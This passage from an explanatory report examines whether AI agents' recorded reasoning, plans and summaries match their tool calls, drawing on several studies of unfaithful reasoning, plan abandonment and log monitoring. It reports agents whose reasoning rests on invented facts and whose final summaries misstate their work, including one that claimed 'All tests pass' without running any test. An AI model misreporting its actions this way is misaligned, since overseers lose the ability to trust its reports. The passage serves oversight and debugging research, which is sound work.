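A model may also lean toward an action before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two small models with built-in reasoning, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The classifier used the state just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would call a tool. It scored above 0.90 in all four tests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

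The researchers then pushed the model's internal state toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play the song. After the push, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. When Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool on one benchmark, its reasoning relied mainly on invented facts or intentions in 53 of the 58 cases on which two judging models agreed.

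These results are strong evidence that reasoning can be an untrue or incomplete account of an action, but weaker evidence that the reasoning had no influence on the action. The researchers kept pushing while the model reasoned, so the push may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action. The early prediction also differed from the one at the end of the reasoning in up to a fifth of cases, so the model may have changed some decisions while reasoning.

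Deciding whether to call a tool is simple, and a model can often do it without writing anything. When a decision takes several steps, the model may have to write down at least some of them. In full runs of the file task, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 22.8% of attempts without reasoning and in at most 2.3% with it. When an agent couldn't have reached a decision without writing, its log is therefore more likely to contain the considerations that mattered.

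### Whether agents carry out the plans they record

Researchers can compare a plan directly with the tool calls that follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to write plans, then had the same models act one step at a time with the plan in context. A run counted as keeping the plan only if the agent carried out every scorable step in order, though it could take other actions in between.

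The share of runs in which the agent kept to its plan ranged from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B kept to 65.9% of its shortest plans but 5.4% of those with more than ten steps. Some decline is inevitable under such a strict rule, because an agent that carries out each step 90% of the time would complete 66% of four-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans.

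In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. In 2,646 sessions, they could compare the agent's actions with plans it had written in ordinary text or with a task-list tool. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps. The researchers sorted steps into only six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another could still count as following its plan. But about a fifth of the steps that their software extracted from ordinary text weren't stated there, which could make abandonment look more common.

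An agent can abandon its plan and still do good work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no relation between how far an agent departed from its plan and whether the developer later changed its code. A sensible agent revises its plan as it learns more. Users sometimes object, though. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 11.5% of users' failure reports concerned departures from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user.

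A plan can help an agent even if the agent doesn't follow it closely. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose prompt usually contained a plan written by developers: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. Of the four models tested, DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, yet it solved far fewer problems without the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models, although only DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely. It is uncertain whether the same holds for plans that agents write themselves.

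An agent can follow a plan while misunderstanding the situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes systems in which a planner sets sub-goals and an actor carries them out. In 82.9% of the cases where the actor followed the sub-goals completely, the two disagreed at least once about the current state of the task. A developer who checked only whether the actions matched the plan would miss these disagreements.

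### What a reader can find

A log is useful for oversight only if a person or program can find the problems in it. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers tailored to the user's preferences. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on the same scale from chance to perfect when given the question, any tool results, the answer and the reasoning. Including the reasoning improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, including the reasoning improved the score by at least 0.02 in every condition.

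People often don't read the full record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which developers said they relied on spot checks, and user studies in which an interface designed for finding errors raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. Many developers read the agent's final summary instead. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the summaries mentioned an average of only 9.4% of the agent's actions. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. One agent wrote "All tests pass" in its summary although it had never run a test.

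Software can make some of these comparisons. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) distinguishes four mismatches between what an agent declares and what it does: it calls a different tool, uses different arguments, omits the call, or makes a call it never mentioned. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a check that flags actions contradicting the reasoning immediately before them. In Olivia's case, such a check could catch an agent that concluded "no charge" in its recorded thought and then made a call that charged for one bag.

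Checking the recorded thought against the tool call is useful even if the thought doesn't faithfully explain the call, because a contradiction between them still deserves attention. But this check can't catch an error that appears in both, such as a misread membership tier.

### Debugging, and what the log retains

When an agent charges a customer by mistake, a think log can help the developer find the cause. If the thought contains the wrong membership tier, the developer can check how the agent read the profile. If it has the right tier but the wrong allowance, the policy text may be unclear. If the whole thought is right, the error arose between the thought and the tool call. Each explanation is a hypothesis that the developer can test by correcting the thought and rerunning the next step.

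Contradictions between successive thoughts are also useful clues. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a run in which RepairAgent, a program that fixes bugs, wrote that its fix had worked and all tests had passed, then wrote at the next step that the bug was still present. A developer who sees this contradiction knows which test result to check, whatever caused the first statement.

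The log can also retain customers' data. In the garden-hose conversation that Li and colleagues print, the agent's thought repeats four of the customer's order numbers. A think call could also copy an address or a payment method from a tool result, or record a guess about the customer's honesty. If the developer stores the log separately, deleting the customer's record from the shop's database won't delete these copies. The developer therefore needs to restrict access to the log and delete old entries, as with the database. A developer who only wants usage statistics can record just the length of each thought, as an early version of Claude Code did, and avoid keeping the text.
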